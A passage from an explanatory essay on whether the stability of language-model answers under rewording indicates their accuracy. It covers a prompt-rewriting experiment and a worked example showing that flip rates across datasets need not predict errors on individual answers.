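An experiment by Xie and colleagues gives better evidence on whether stability and quality must move together. They had a program rewrite prompts using technical terms and explicit directions, then tested 2,000 samples in each of six areas. The standard deviation of the judge's scores fell in all six. The mean rose in four, including coding, where it went from 77.2 to 83.2. In creative writing, the standard deviation fell from 9.1 to 4.3, but the mean also fell, from 78.9 to 72.6. Medical answers also became more stable and slightly worse, so an engineer using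 stability to measure quality would have mistaken both declines for improvements.

### From whole models to single answers

The share of variance explained is the same in both directions, so the 92.4 per cent that Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found supports estimating accuracy from consistency as much as the reverse. A hospital without labels can learn something about accuracy from how often answers change, provided that mistakes usually vary with the input. Once it has measured accuracy on enough labelled cases, it has little need to estimate accuracy this way, but the rate of change still shows how often two versions of the same case would get different answers.

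We can't conclude anything certain about individual answers from a correlation between datasets. Suppose a model answers 100 questions from each of three datasets, and rewording the questions changes the following shares of its answers.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Right answers that flip | Wrong answers that flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| B | 70% | 30% | 30% |
| C | 50% | 50% | 50% |

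The overall flip rate predicts accuracy perfectly, because the two always add up to 100 per cent. But within each dataset, answers that flip are no more likely to be wrong than answers that don't.

Pooling the datasets makes flips appear to predict errors. Over all 300 questions, 39 per cent of the wrong answers flip and 26 per cent of the right ones do, so flips detect errors with an AUROC of 0.56. This signal comes entirely from the difference in difficulty between the datasets. Testing whether fragility helps predict if a single answer is correct, beyond what uncertainty already does, therefore requires running the residual test within one dataset, as Kim and colleagues did with masked attention heads.
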